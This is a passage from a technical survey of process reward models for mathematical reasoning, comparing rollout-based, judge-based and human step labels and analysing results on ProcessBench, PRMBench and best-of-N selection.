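A formula decides which stored rollout to search next. Each one gets a score that depends on the success rate $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ of the partial solution $s$ it started from and on its length in tokens:

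$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot 0.9^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/500}.$$

A 250-token rollout scores 0.87 if seven of the eight rollouts from the same point succeeded, and 0.52 if only one did. The program prefers failed rollouts from points where success was likely. Luo and colleagues modelled this preference on how OpenAI chose convincing wrong answers for its reviewers. A second term in the selection rule favours partial solutions that the program has seldom visited, so that it doesn't keep returning to one part of the tree. The program stops after 100 searches per question or when it runs out of rollouts to search.

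With the same computing budget, the group collected 200,000 labelled examples by checking every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. Binary search reduces the number of checks on a 16-piece solution by at most a factor of four, so most of the gain must come from reusing rollouts. However, examples from one tree share their opening steps, so these 15 million probably contain less variety than 15 million from separate solutions would. The group trained on a random 1.5 million of them.

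### Hard and soft labels in training

Luo and colleagues trained their main PRM on soft labels. In an example from their paper, a partial solution has a success rate of 0.25 after four steps, 0.5 after six, and zero after seven. OmegaPRM treats the first six steps as correct, but the soft label after the fourth is only 0.25. A score of 0.25 from a PRM trained on human labels would mean "probably wrong".

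They also compared the training methods on a small set of steps from MATH test problems. The PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. A third method, which trained the PRM to prefer the better of two continuations from the same point, scored 64.2%. The group does not explain how it labelled the test steps. If it used rollouts, the 70.1% measures agreement with other rollout labels and is only weak evidence of agreement with human reviewers.

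Other evidence on the choice is mixed. Zihan Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, developed a method called MiPS at about the same time as Math-Shepherd and independently of it. They argue that soft labels underrate sound steps, because an imperfect completer often fails from them, while hard labels overrate steps, because a single success is enough. The best rule for turning step scores into a solution score should then depend on the label. On GSM8K, with three different 7-billion-parameter models, taking the highest step score worked best for PRMs trained on soft labels, and taking the lowest worked best for those trained on hard labels:

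| Labels and scoring rule | Llemma | Llemma, extra mathematical training | Mistral, extra mathematical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, highest step score | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft, lowest step score | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, highest step score | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, lowest step score | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Ranking solutions by their highest-scoring step works here because each score estimates the chance of a correct answer, so a high score on any step is a good sign for the whole solution. The rule would make no sense if the scores were a reviewer's verdicts on each step. Almost every wrong solution starts with some sound steps, and one of them would be enough to earn full marks.

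The MiPS group also found that leaving out the scores of early steps often improved results. They attribute this to rollouts predicting the outcome poorly when most of the solution is still to come. Human reviewers tend to find early steps easier to judge, since there is less to keep track of.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft labels, both from eight rollouts per step, and the two had the same average score on ProcessBench. Soft labels therefore seem better only in some set-ups. Both kinds of label still depend on the completer.

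### The claim to beat human labels

Luo and colleagues compared OmegaPRM with other sources of labels by training a PRM on each dataset and using it to weight the votes for each final answer among 64 solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems answered correctly. The MATH test has the 500 problems OpenAI used.

| Test and generator | No PRM (majority vote) | Math-Shepherd's published labels | Rollouts from every step of Gemini's solutions | PRM800K | OmegaPRM |
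|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemini Pro | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| MATH, Gemma 2 27B | 54.7 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| GSM8K, Gemini Pro | 92.7 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B | 90.6 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

OmegaPRM's labels beat the human ones in all four rows, so the direction of the result is probably not due to luck. But the margins are small, and the largest, 69.4% against 67.6%, is a difference of nine problems out of 500.

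PRM800K's weak result is more surprising than OmegaPRM's lead. OpenAI's PRM had beaten majority voting by 8.6 points on the same 500 problems, but with Gemini Pro the same labels added only 0.4 points. OpenAI used a GPT-4 base model as its PRM, used its own generator, and had the PRM choose a single solution instead of weighting votes. Any of these differences could have reduced the gain, and none of them concerns the quality of the reviewers' judgement.

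Shao and colleagues gave the mismatch in generators as one reason for Math-Shepherd's lead over PRM800K, and that mismatch applies to Gemini too. Like Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM had more labels than PRM800K, with 1.5 million against about 800,000.

Math-Shepherd's advantage disappeared when neither dataset matched the generator. Sun and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each dataset and had it choose among 128 MATH solutions from three models that had produced neither dataset. The PRM trained on human labels did better for all three, with 35.8% against 34.6% for Gemma 2 2B, 56.2% against 48.8% for Phi-3-mini and 62.2% against 55.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

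Matching the generator is not enough, however. In the Google comparison, the brute-force rollout labels came from Gemini's own solutions but did not improve Gemini's results over majority voting on MATH. OmegaPRM also used Gemini's solutions and gained 2.2 points, probably because it had more examples or selected for surprising failures.

All of these comparisons score final answers, which a PRM trained on rollouts learns to predict. Rollout labels could therefore score higher in these comparisons even if they agree with reviewers less often.

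Both groups acknowledge part of the problem. Shao and colleagues describe the effect of noisy labels on the PRM as "still undetermined", and Luo and colleagues call for a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues later ran such a comparison and also tested whether the PRMs could find the first error.

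## ProcessBench and PRMBench: testing models against marked errors

A PRM can be good at picking solutions with correct final answers and still judge individual steps badly. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su et al., 2025) measured both skills in seven PRMs. Choosing among eight solutions to each competition problem, Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a correct one 74.3% of the time, slightly ahead of a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team at 73.4%. On a test of individual steps, Math-Shepherd's PRM scored lowest of the seven, with 47.0 against 65.5 for the Qwen model.

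The seven PRMs' rankings on the two tests were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation (Somers' D) of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was partly because the best-of-8 results all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, too close together for a reliable ranking. With six more PRMs and two more datasets, the correlation rose to 0.28. But best-of-8 results can't measure fidelity if they are nearly the same for PRMs with very different step judgements.

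A direct test needs solutions whose steps people have judged. PRM800K's test set was a poor source because it contains only 90 complete solutions, all from one generator. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at Alibaba, contains 3,400 solutions from twelve generators.

### How experts marked the first error

ProcessBench contains 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two datasets consist mainly of Olympiad-level problems. Open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. Some models put line breaks after every phrase and others after long paragraphs, so a language model divided each solution again into logically complete steps. Half of the solutions from each dataset have a correct final answer.

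People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept, or a missing condition or justification. Even these experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so they received the reference solution and answer, with instructions to still check every step.

One problem asks for the whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but the third step wrongly equates $\cos\theta$ with $\cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the opposite sign. The experts marked that step as the first error. The correct answer is 152.

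Three experts reviewed each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three had given the same verdict. They discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, as well as the few (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find. Overall, they discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because the experts disagreed.

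| Subset | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error | Right answers with a faulty step | First three experts agreed, error present | First three experts agreed, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

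More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct answer contain a faulty step, so checking only the final answer would miss a lot of bad reasoning there.

Finding the first error is hard for people too, especially on difficult problems. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions the group kept, but only about 46% of all the solutions they reviewed, including the 30% the group discarded.

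The agreement rates also give a rough estimate of how often one expert alone would match the final label. If the first three agreed, each of them matched it. If a fourth expert settled the matter, two of the first three had matched it, and if a fifth did, two of the first four had. For Omni-MATH solutions with an error, 47.8% needed three experts, 25.6% needed four and 26.6% needed five, so the first expert matched the label in about

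$$0.478 + 0.256 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.266 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.78$$

of cases. For Omni-MATH solutions without an error, the same calculation gives 0.92. These estimates are generous, because each expert's own vote helped to decide the label and the group had already removed the most disputed solutions.

### From step scores to an F1 score

A model taking the test must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. Let $a$ be its accuracy on solutions with an error, where it must name exactly the right step, and $b$ its accuracy on solutions without one. The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean

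$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This group trained the lenient Qwen PRM on PRM800K. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 29.8% of the flawed solutions and accepted 86.3% of the sound ones, for an F1 score of $2 \times 29.8 \times 86.3 / 116.1 = 44.3$. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the second accuracy as 86.1%, which gives the same F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, and it is lower than their ordinary average of 58 because it stays close to the weaker one. A model that approves every solution therefore scores 0 instead of 50. The overall ProcessBench score is the average of the four subsets' F1 scores.

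A PRM gives each step a score, so a threshold is needed to identify an error. A common rule, described in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error. If no step does, the solution is predicted to be correct. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.97, 0.62 and 0.35, and the experts marked the third. A threshold of 0.5 finds the error, a threshold of 0.7 flags the second step and gets no credit, and a threshold of 0.3 misses the error.

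Published scores are slightly less comparable because papers choose thresholds differently. For PRMs whose scores have no natural cut-off, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 on the GSM8K subset, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used the best one for the MATH subset. Both groups therefore tuned on part of the test. The effect is usually small. For example, one 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 22.9 on OlympiadBench with the GSM8K threshold and 27.1 with the best threshold for OlympiadBench.

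The F1 score also treats accepting a flawed solution the same as rejecting it at the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures. In the GPRM group's analysis, a PRM that couldn't see the later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Such a model would be much more useful than its score suggests for filtering out bad solutions, but not for replacing a line-by-line reviewer.

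### PRMBench and its planted errors

PRMBench has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, and its solutions average 13.4 steps. Song and colleagues started with solutions that PRM800K's reviewers had found entirely correct, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite them to contain a particular kind of error. This made it possible to test each kind separately, which ProcessBench does not do. The benchmark has nine kinds of test in three categories:

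| Category | What a model has to notice | People | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundant steps and circular reasoning | 81.0 | 66.2 | 54.6 |
| Soundness | False claims, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, confident falsehoods | 84.3 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Sensitivity | Missing conditions and subtle traps, while still accepting different valid solutions | 86.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
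| Overall | | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

The score in the table, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores computed over single steps, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying wrong steps. The published results equal the plain average of the two. GPT-4o, for example, scored 86.9 on correct steps and 46.7 on wrong ones, for an overall score of 66.8. Only about 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in an average solution are wrong, so a model that approved every step would score about 92 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, or 46 overall. A score around 50 is therefore only slightly better than approving every step.

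Gemini 2.0 Thinking, a Google model that reasons before it answers, tied with OpenAI's o1-mini for the best model score in the paper, at 68.8. The group tested o1-mini on only 394 cases to save money. The human score of 83.8 comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, who judged 450 cases. Each volunteer handled three of the nine kinds of test, so the human score for each kind depends on one person's judgement. The 15-point gap is large enough to show that people did better, but the exact human score is uncertain.

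The simplicity category measures something other than correctness, since a redundant step can be true. In the redundancy test, the Qwen model accepted 97.4% of the correct steps but flagged only 5.4% of the redundant ones. Song and colleagues note that PRM800K's neutral label often corresponds to redundant steps. If a trainer counts neutral steps as correct, a PRM that imitates OpenAI's reviewers well will do badly on this part of PRMBench.

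### Trained models and judges that reason

Zheng and colleagues also prompted general language models to act as judges. Unlike OpenAI's PRM, a judge can recalculate a line or test a claim before judging it, which could help with mistakes like the one in the dog-walking problem.

Prompting alone did not make every model good at finding errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, averaged 5.1 on ProcessBench because it rejected almost every correct solution. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 87.9.

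The next table compares o1-mini, GPRM-14B (a PRM with 14 billion parameters), and the estimate for one human expert, calculated as above for each subset.

| Subset | One expert (estimate) | o1-mini | GPT-4o | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92 | 93.2 | 79.2 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 90 | 88.9 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 87 | 87.2 | 51.4 | 73.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 85 | 82.4 | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Average | 88 | 87.9 | 61.9 | 75.8 |

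By this estimate, o1-mini agreed with the experts' final verdicts about as often as a single expert did, even though it lacked the reference solutions that the experts had. The estimate probably overstates the single expert's agreement, so the true comparison is probably more favourable to o1-mini.

Repeating a check and taking a vote can also make a judge more reliable. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 71.5 with a vote over eight sampled verdicts, but only 49.1 with its single most likely answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested voting on individual steps. They marked 788 steps without seeing the model's verdicts. A single check by Qwen3-32B agreed with their marks on 76% of the steps, and the majority verdict from sixteen checks agreed on 89%.

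The division between PRMs and judges has become less clear, because some PRMs now write out a check before scoring a step. GPRM does this and also reads the steps that follow. In results published in November 2026, GPRM-14B scored highest among the PRMs compared on both benchmarks, with 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench. Its PRMBench score is higher than those of o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking, though about nine points below the human score. However, GPRM may have been trained on some of the original solutions behind PRMBench, because both the benchmark and GPRM's training material draw partly on PRM800K's training set.

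The comparison leaves out Qwen's larger, 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scored higher on ProcessBench, at 78.3. *GenPRM* reports that its own 7-billion-parameter model did better still when several of the model's written checks were combined by vote. Among judges, o1-mini still had the highest ProcessBench score in the GPRM group's table, at 87.9. All the judges in that table date from 2024, so the score reflects which models researchers had tested more than what current models can do.

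Evaluations of newer judges have moved to harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended competition questions, and people spent over 500 hours marking the steps. On the same task of finding the first error, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. A high ProcessBench score therefore doesn't show that a PRM can check the work of a much stronger generator.

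*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) tested several judges on Hard2Verify rather than ProcessBench, because ProcessBench's solutions are much shorter. It used balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that a judge flags and the share of correct steps that it accepts, so the scores are not comparable with ProcessBench's. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 with the paper's prompt and 85.3 with the original Hard2Verify prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5, while the strongest PRMs in the original evaluation had scored between 35 and 60. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

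### What the experts' labels leave uncertain

A model that disagrees with a ProcessBench label may be right. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the benchmark's error locations may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad problems, and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed some of the hardest cases. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini rejected about 20 of the 241 solutions that the experts had passed, and some of the rejected solutions may contain errors that the experts missed.

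That has happened on another benchmark. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviews cases from IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded Olympiad proofs, in which a judge rejected a proof that the benchmark labeled correct. Most of the proofs rejected by GPT-5-mini or a stronger model did contain a critical error, while smaller models often rejected good proofs for no valid reason. If ProcessBench's labels miss errors in the same way, it underrates strong judges more than weak ones.

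Strong judge models also disagree about what counts as an error. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) used two of them to label the same solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, with more than 60,000 step labels in total. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 10.1%. GPT-5-mini flagged nearly every step that Claude flagged, so the difference is mostly in how strict they are.

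People can differ in the same way if their instructions differ. ProcessBench's experts could mark a step wrong for lacking a necessary justification. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tells its annotators not to treat an omitted proof as a false claim, but to count as an error a false statement that a model makes while exploring an idea it later drops. If a solution skips a proof and later makes a false claim, annotators who correctly follow the two sets of instructions could therefore mark different steps as the first error.

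Steps after the first error are even harder to label. In the cosine problem, the step after the false identity is $\cos(-28^\circ) = \cos 28^\circ$, which is true but needed only because of the earlier mistake. ProcessBench avoids this difficulty by scoring only the first error, so it can't show whether a PRM would recognise good work that follows a mistake, such as the correct factorization of $20!$ in OpenAI's sample record.

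Researchers who do score steps after the first error need a rule for judging them. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same convention as DeepMind and counts them all as wrong, but notes that this may not match how reasoning works. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong only if it relies on the earlier error. That rule is closer to how a careful reviewer thinks, but it requires annotators to trace which steps depend on which.

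PRMBench labels every step, and one of its published examples shows that these labels can mark true statements as wrong. The problem is to compute a product of four terms involving cosines. GPT-4o's altered solution introduces an irrelevant formula for the sum of two sines, and the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong. However, step 9 states the formula correctly, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12, which treats $\sin(\pi/4)$ as 1. Step 14 is marked wrong even though it correctly says that using the formula doesn't help. Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted steps 9, 11 and 14 and lost credit for each, although a reviewer checking only for false statements would have accepted them too. Volunteers checked a tenth of PRMBench's cases and found more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, so as many as 500 of the 6,216 cases could have an unsuitable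 alteration.

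## The Qwen team's comparison of human, judge and rollout labels

ProcessBench let researchers test which kind of step label trains a PRM to find the errors that careful reviewers find. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained separate versions of one small model on human labels, a language model's verdicts and rollout labels. They tested each version on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, which measures how well a PRM chooses solutions with correct answers. The version trained on human labels had the least data and was the best at finding errors, but two versions trained on automatic labels did better on best-of-8.

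### Four training sets for one model

The team began with the usual recipe for rollout labels. It collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts from every step. The resulting PRMs scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the much smaller PRM800K scored 56.5. That gap led to a fuller comparison of four training sets:

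| Training set | Samples | Writer of the solutions | Source of the step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 264,000 | OpenAI's GPT-4 generator | People |
| Judge labels | 860,000 | Qwen2-Math-Instruct models | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to check each step |
| Rollout labels | The same 860,000 | Qwen2-Math-Instruct models | Rollouts by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models |
| Math-Shepherd's published data | 440,000 | Smaller open models | Rollouts by LLemma-7B |

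All four PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter math model. The team replaced the model's next-token prediction layer with a small one that outputs a score. For rollouts it used hard labels, and it dropped the steps after the first one labelled wrong. PRM800K supplied more samples than the 75,000 solutions it contains, probably because each alternative step a reviewer rated creates a separate partial solution.

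The judge was the only one of the three label sources without the correct answer. Its prompt contained the problem and the solution to check, and told it to analyze each paragraph, recalculate where useful, and stop at the first error. PRM800K's reviewers could see the correct answer, and rollout labels depend on it entirely.

### Finding the first error

The ProcessBench F1 scores were:

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
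|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollout | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Rollout (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels found the first error in 62.3% of flawed solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, compared with 53.1% for human labels and 44.0% for judge labels. A good completer usually finishes such problems correctly from a sound step, so eight failures in a row are strong evidence of an error.

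On Olympiad-level problems the same PRM did badly in both directions, as its two accuracies show:

| Labels | OlympiadBench: errors found | OlympiadBench: sound solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 35.7% | 87.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Judge | 24.7% | 97.1% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Rollout | 12.7% | 41.3% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
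| Rollout (Math-Shepherd) | 7.4% | 93.8% | 4.0% | 95.0% |

A flawed Omni-MATH solution has 8.6 steps on average, so picking a step at random would find the first error about 12% of the time. The rollout-trained PRM did no better than that, and it also rejected almost half of the sound solutions. The labels are a plausible cause of these false rejections. On hard problems, all eight rollouts from a sound step often fail, so the PRM trains on many sound steps marked as wrong and learns to give low scores to work on hard problems.

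The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted nearly every solution, sound or flawed. Rollout labels therefore do not give every PRM trained on them the same bias. The result depends on the problems, the completer, the writing style of the solutions and the starting model. Math-Shepherd's own team released a PRM trained on the same labels but from a different starting model, and it accepted 73.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and found 14.2% of the errors.

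### What the PRM kept of the judge's skill

Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge itself on ProcessBench, which shows directly how much performance was lost by training a PRM to reproduce its verdicts. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 61.2, and the PRM averaged 46.5, about 15 points lower. The judge was already lenient, and the PRM was more lenient on every subset, finding fewer errors and accepting more of the sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, for instance, the judge found 36.6% of the errors and the PRM found 22.3%.

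Some loss was likely, because the judge has ten times as many parameters as the PRM and writes out an analysis of each step before judging it, while the PRM scores all the steps in one pass. The training data may have added to the loss. If the judge misses most errors in hard solutions, the PRM trains on many flawed steps labelled "correct".

This loss did not appear in best-of-8. When the judge chose among eight solutions by taking the one with the highest share of steps it accepted, its choice was correct on 65.5% of problems, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for the PRM. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that scored 71.5 on ProcessBench, also reached 65.3% with this method. Both judges did better when they compared solutions in pairs, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reaching 66.6% and QwQ-32B-Preview 67.6%. Changing the selection method therefore affected the result more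 than the ten-point difference between the judges in error finding did.

### Choosing among eight solutions

For the main best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to every problem in the seven benchmarks, and each PRM ranked them by the product of their step scores. The table gives the average across all seven benchmarks and the results for two of them. Minerva Math is a set of 272 university-level problems in science and mathematics.

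| Method of choosing | Average of seven benchmarks | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels | 65.9% | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| Judge labels | 65.3% | 39.0% | 43.7% |
| Human labels | 64.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | 64.3% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 41.2% | 44.4% |
| Upper limit (any of the eight correct) | 74.7% | 49.3% | 59.6% |

The top three PRMs finished in the reverse of their ProcessBench order, and none of them beat a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues built much of their paper around this reversal. It does not extend to the fourth PRM, which was trained on Math-Shepherd's data and came last on both tests.

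The reversal is also small and uneven. The four PRMs differed by 1.6 points in best-of-8 and by 27.6 points on ProcessBench. The rollout-trained PRM led the human-trained one by an average of 1.0 point, but more than two thirds of that lead came from Minerva Math, where it led by 13 problems. Its lead averaged 0.4 points on the other six benchmarks, and the human-trained PRM was ahead on OlympiadBench.

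The team repeated the best-of-N test with a larger generator, and again with 64 solutions per problem on a different set of benchmarks, but published these results for only two of the four PRMs. The PRMs trained on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's data scored almost the same both times, at 69.4% and 69.5% with the larger generator and 55.2% and 54.9% with 64 solutions. These results give no reason to prefer either PRM, although the one trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 on ProcessBench and the other scores 28.9.

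### The scoring rule changes the order

The best-of-8 ranking depends on how the step scores become one score for the whole solution. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compare three rules:

| Labels | Lowest step score | Product of step scores | Last step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Judge | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Rollout | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
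| Rollout (Math-Shepherd) | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |

When each response is scored by its lowest step score, the PRMs trained on human and judge labels lead and the rollout-trained PRM comes last of the four. The reversal therefore appears only with the other two common rules, which use the product of the step scores and the last step's score.

The rollout-trained PRMs do best under the last-step rule, which puts one of them slightly above the majority vote, at 66.7% against 66.2%. A version trained on 3 million rollout-labelled samples reached 66.9%. The human-trained PRM did worst under the last-step rule. This pattern fits the difference between a step's correctness and its value, since multiplying estimates of value counts the same uncertainty several times.

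Zhang and colleagues recommend the last-step rule for anyone who must use a rollout-trained PRM in best-of-N. Under this rule only the last score counts, so the PRM is used as an ORM, which they note departs from a PRM's original purpose.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The team's main explanation for the reversal is that best-of-8 rewards any solution with the right answer, including those whose reasoning a reviewer would reject. The team sampled solutions with correct answers from the generator used in the best-of-8 test and had people check every step. They found at least one faulty step in 5.1% of the solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

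In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had found similar rates across twelve generators, and every generator's rate rose with problem difficulty. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of Olympiad solutions, suggests one reason. It found that models often reached the final answer by trial and error or by generalising from a few cases, which can produce the right number without an argument for it.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes other ways that flawed solutions reach correct final answers. A solution may find some of the answers without showing that there are no more, or give a wrong list of numbers that happens to have the right sum of squares. The paper also describes "miracle steps", in which invalid work leads suddenly to the correct answer. One model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get $x = -827$, and wrote the correct value,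 $x = 73$, in the next line.

A solution can contain a faulty step and still have a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* sorted the errors in 24 reasoning traces that had reached correct answers. Eight errors were in a line of thought that the model later dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not change the requested conclusion. In only two traces did the model lack a valid argument for its answer. The sample is small and comes from different material, so these proportions may not hold for the Qwen solutions. But a PRM that rejected all 24 traces would agree with a line-by-line reviewer, while a reader who cares only whether the argument works would accept 22 of them.

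Zhang and colleagues then tested the PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer and a faulty step. Averaged over the four subsets, the share in which each PRM found the error was:

- 38.2% with human labels
- 26.2% with judge labels
- 22.2% with rollout labels
- 3.8% with Math-Shepherd's labels

These averages weight GSM8K's seven solutions as heavily as Omni-MATH's 259. Counting every solution equally lowers the human figure to 33% and leaves the Math-Shepherd figure at about 4%. Even the best of the four PRMs missed most of these errors.

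On the team's explanation, a PRM that notices faulty reasoning scores lower in best-of-8 because it passes over lucky answers, meaning correct answers reached through faulty steps, that a less careful PRM would keep. This surely happens sometimes, but the team's numbers only modestly support it as the cause of the human-trained PRM's deficit. If it were the main cause, that PRM should lose most on the benchmarks with the most lucky answers. Of the three best-of-8 benchmarks where the team measured the rate of lucky answers, OlympiadBench has the highest, and there the human-trained PRM did best of the four PRMs. Most of its deficit came from Minerva Math, where the team did not measure the rate.

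The difference between ranking solutions and judging them individually probably contributes as well. Best-of-8 compares solutions to the same problem, so a PRM that scores every solution to a hard problem too low can still rank them correctly. ProcessBench compares each score with a fixed cut-off, so those low scores make the PRM reject sound work. The rollout-trained PRM rejected 58.7% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, yet in best-of-8 it chose correct answers to OlympiadBench problems almost as often as the human-trained PRM. A PRM with this kind of error can still help choose a good answer, but it can't reliably show whether a particular solution is sound.

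### Does rollout training produce a value model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout labels are weak because they measure value instead of correctness, so a PRM trained on them is really a value model. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) likewise describes its model as a value-based verifier, and treats the share of successful rollouts as an unbiased estimate of the partial solution's value under the completer.

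If the description is right, several things should follow that the team's published results can check. One is that a rollout-trained PRM should overlook errors mainly when they leave the answer intact, whereas a PRM that judges steps should find an error about equally often in either case. The published detection rates and the sizes of the subsets are enough to separate the two cases for the PRMs trained on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's data:

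| Subset | Human labels, answer wrong | Human labels, answer right | Math-Shepherd labels, answer wrong | Math-Shepherd labels, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.6% | 50.0% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.0% | 31.7% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 30.6% | 28.2% | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The human-trained PRM found errors almost as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found them at most half as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. This difference is the comparison's clearest sign that the label source changed what the PRM learned to look for, as well as how well it learned. The team published only averages for the PRMs trained on the 860,000 solutions, so their results can't be split this way.

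Xie and colleagues also trained their own PRM on rollout labels and published its step scores for a solution that needs the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly writes the number as $3 \times 7 \times 481$, but then treats 481 as prime, although it is $13 \times 37$. A reviewer would reject that step and stop. The PRM gave it 0.89, and its next scores were 0.87, 0.62 and 0.59. This gradual fall as the solution moved toward the wrong answer is consistent with a forecast of the final result, since a model completing the solution might still go back and factor 481.

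In their other example the score moves the opposite way. A correct solution subtracts two base-3 numbers. The PRM gave 0.40 to the step that correctly converts $212_3$ to 23, then 0.67 and 0.70 to the steps after it, and 0.91 to the final answer. If a score meant that all the steps so far were correct, a doubtful early step would keep the later scores down. Xie and colleagues picked these two cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases show that this behaviour occurs but not how often.

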